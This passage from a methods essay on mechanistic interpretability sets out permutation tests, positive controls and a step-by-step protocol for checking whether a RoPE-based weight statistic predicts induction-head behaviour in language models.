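Bias terms complicate the controls, because Bento tested only models without them and a query or key bias contributes to the score outside M. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) shows that, under mild conditions, a single matrix per head can account for both biases and RoPE. An analyst could compute ρ from such matrices, but would have to check that the result keeps the invariance Bento proved. Khan and colleagues' partly rotary Llama-style models avoid the problem if they omit biases, as Llama-3 does.

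### A permutation for ρ

Column permutation suits ρ because it changes only the numerator. After each shuffle, the analyst would recompute ρ for every head and correlate it with the unchanged induction scores, then count the shuffles whose correlation is at least as negative as the original correlation. The add-one formula then gives the p-value.

The average of the scrambled correlations is as important as the p-value. If the scrambles in TinyLlama averaged −0.68 with little spread, the true correlation of −0.71 might still be stronger than all of them, but arbitrary planes would produce nearly all of the association. If the scrambles averaged −0.20, most of the association would depend on the real assignment.

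A scrambled ρ still contains the denominator, so it can correlate with induction for the same reason as the GPT-2 placebo. An analyst can remove this influence by dividing each head's true ρ by its own average under scrambling:

relative ρ = true ρ / average scrambled ρ

Because ‖M‖² cancels, relative ρ measures only how large the true change is compared with the change under arbitrary planes. A value of 0.5 would mean that the head's real arrangement halves the effect of the rotation. If relative ρ also correlated negatively with induction, that would be much better evidence for Bento's explanation than the raw correlation.

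The pairing and the frequencies need separate tests here too. In a 64-dimensional head with a base of 10,000, the slowest plane turns by only 0.27 radians over 2,048 tokens, so a head's ρ can be substantially lower just because its longest columns are in that plane. A full shuffle would detect this, but only the restricted permutations described earlier could show whether it also matters which columns are paired.

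Some models share key weights between heads. In Llama-3-8B, each group of four heads uses the same ones, so all four should receive the same shuffle. Otherwise the analysis would put the same key columns in several conflicting orders.

Each shuffle needs only the dot products of the columns, as with the imaginary share. Running 10,000 shuffles for 1,000 heads of 64 dimensions at 12 distances takes a few trillion simple operations, which a graphics processor can finish quickly.

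Bento's practical application needs a different null. YaRN is a method for extending a model's context by rescaling its RoPE frequencies. Bento applied it to every head of Mistral-7B, and then only to the half with the highest ρ:

| Heads changed | Perplexity at 512 tokens | Perplexity at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| All | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| The half with the highest ρ | 12.92 | 130.34 |

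The targeted version does less damage, but it also changes half as many heads, so changing any other half might do as little damage. The right comparison is with many random halves that have the same number of heads in each layer, and with the half that has the lowest ρ.

### A positive control

A permutation test that finds nothing is informative only if it could have found something. A positive control checks this with an effect that the analyst has planted. For example, take a head with four rotary columns, a fast plane that turns by 1 radian per token and a slow one that turns by 0.01. Two columns have the unit vectors e₁ and e₂ as both their query and key weights, and the other two are zero. M is the same wherever the columns go, but ρ is not:

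| Position of the two nonzero columns | ρ over distances 1, 2 and 4 |
|---|---|
| Both in the slow plane | 0.0007 |
| One in each plane | 0.83 |
| Both in the fast plane | 2.35 |

A random order puts both columns in the slow plane one time in six, so a single head this small could never give a p-value below 0.05. A useful control needs heads of realistic size, and as many as the model has. The analyst could start from the weights of a real model, put each head's columns in random order, and assign simulated induction scores. The analyst would then move the longest columns towards the slow planes in heads with high scores. Reordering the columns leaves M unchanged, so any extra association between ρ and the scores must come from the planted arrangement.

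Running the complete analysis on a few hundred datasets with effects planted at several strengths would show the smallest effect that the test detects in, say, 80% of runs. When no effect is planted, the test should report p < 0.05 in at most about 5% of runs. A higher rate would indicate an error in the code or an invalid set of permutations.

This example plants an effect of frequency. An analyst could plant an effect of partners by building heads like the four-column example used earlier to explain shuffling.

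Li's small trained models could provide a less artificial control for claims about the phase. An analysis meant to detect use of the phase should distinguish the previous-token heads of models trained with a penalty on the phase from those of models trained without one. Each model has only eight heads, so the analyst would have to pool heads across the five random seeds.

### What each combination of results would allow

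The placebo and the permutation can each succeed or fail, which gives four outcomes for a claim like Bento's:

| Placebo model | True pairing against permutations | Strongest claim the results allow |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | Beats them | The association is specific to the RoPE models tested and depends on how RoPE assigns columns to planes and frequencies |
| No signal | Does not beat them | The association is specific to the RoPE models tested, but there is no evidence that the exact assignment matters |
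| Signal | Beats them | A general property of the weights predicts the behaviour, and the RoPE assignment adds to the prediction |
| Signal | Does not beat them | The statistic predicts the behaviour, but there is no evidence that RoPE is involved |

"No signal" should mean that the interval for the placebo correlation excludes any association large enough to matter. A result that is only nonsignificant belongs in neither row. Failure to beat the permutations is weak evidence against the claim unless the positive control shows that the test could have detected an effect of the relevant size.

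Li's results for Pythia-410m lie between the first two rows, and those for Pythia-1.4B fit the second. For ρ, the third row seems most likely, since statistics of M already track induction in GPT-2 and slow planes are an obvious way to weaken a head's response to position. This is a guess, and the first check on singular values, which would take an afternoon, could overturn it.

### A protocol

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers declare what they are trying to explain, quantify their uncertainty, test explicit nulls and state the scope of the claim. The paper exempts exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses, which may be a fair description of Bento's short workshop paper. For a claim that a weight statistic reveals a mechanism, the following order would apply those recommendations:

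1. State the claim and its level. "ρ predicts induction because of RoPE" is a claim about the architecture. Claims about the rotary block, the pairing or the frequencies are more specific, and each needs its own null.
2. List what each null preserves and what it destroys, and reject any null that preserves everything the statistic depends on or destroys the behaviour.
3. Fix the analysis before running it. This includes the statistic, the estimator, the direction of the test, the number of draws, and whether all heads share a permutation. Ten thousand draws are affordable for ρ. Name one primary test and label the rest as secondary.
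4. Run the positive control, and the same analysis with no planted effect. If the test misses a large planted effect, improve it before looking at the real result.
5. Run the placebos, starting with the cheapest. Use many random bases and blocks, and prefer models with matched training or unused columns in the same heads.
6. Run the permutations, with separate versions for pairing and frequency if the claim distinguishes them.
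7. Report effect sizes with intervals that allow for the similarity of heads within a layer, and publish every null value. Li's averages for the scrambled pairings, for example, hide how widely the individual shuffles varied.
8. Test the claim across models, with one result per model. Bento's four correlations are all negative, but if either sign were equally likely, that would happen one time in 16, and two of the four models belong to the SmolLM2 family. A fifth model with a negative correlation would bring the one-sided p-value to 1/32, or 0.031, provided that the models are independent and the analyst predicted the sign. Four RoPE models and four placebo models would allow a direct comparison of the two groups.
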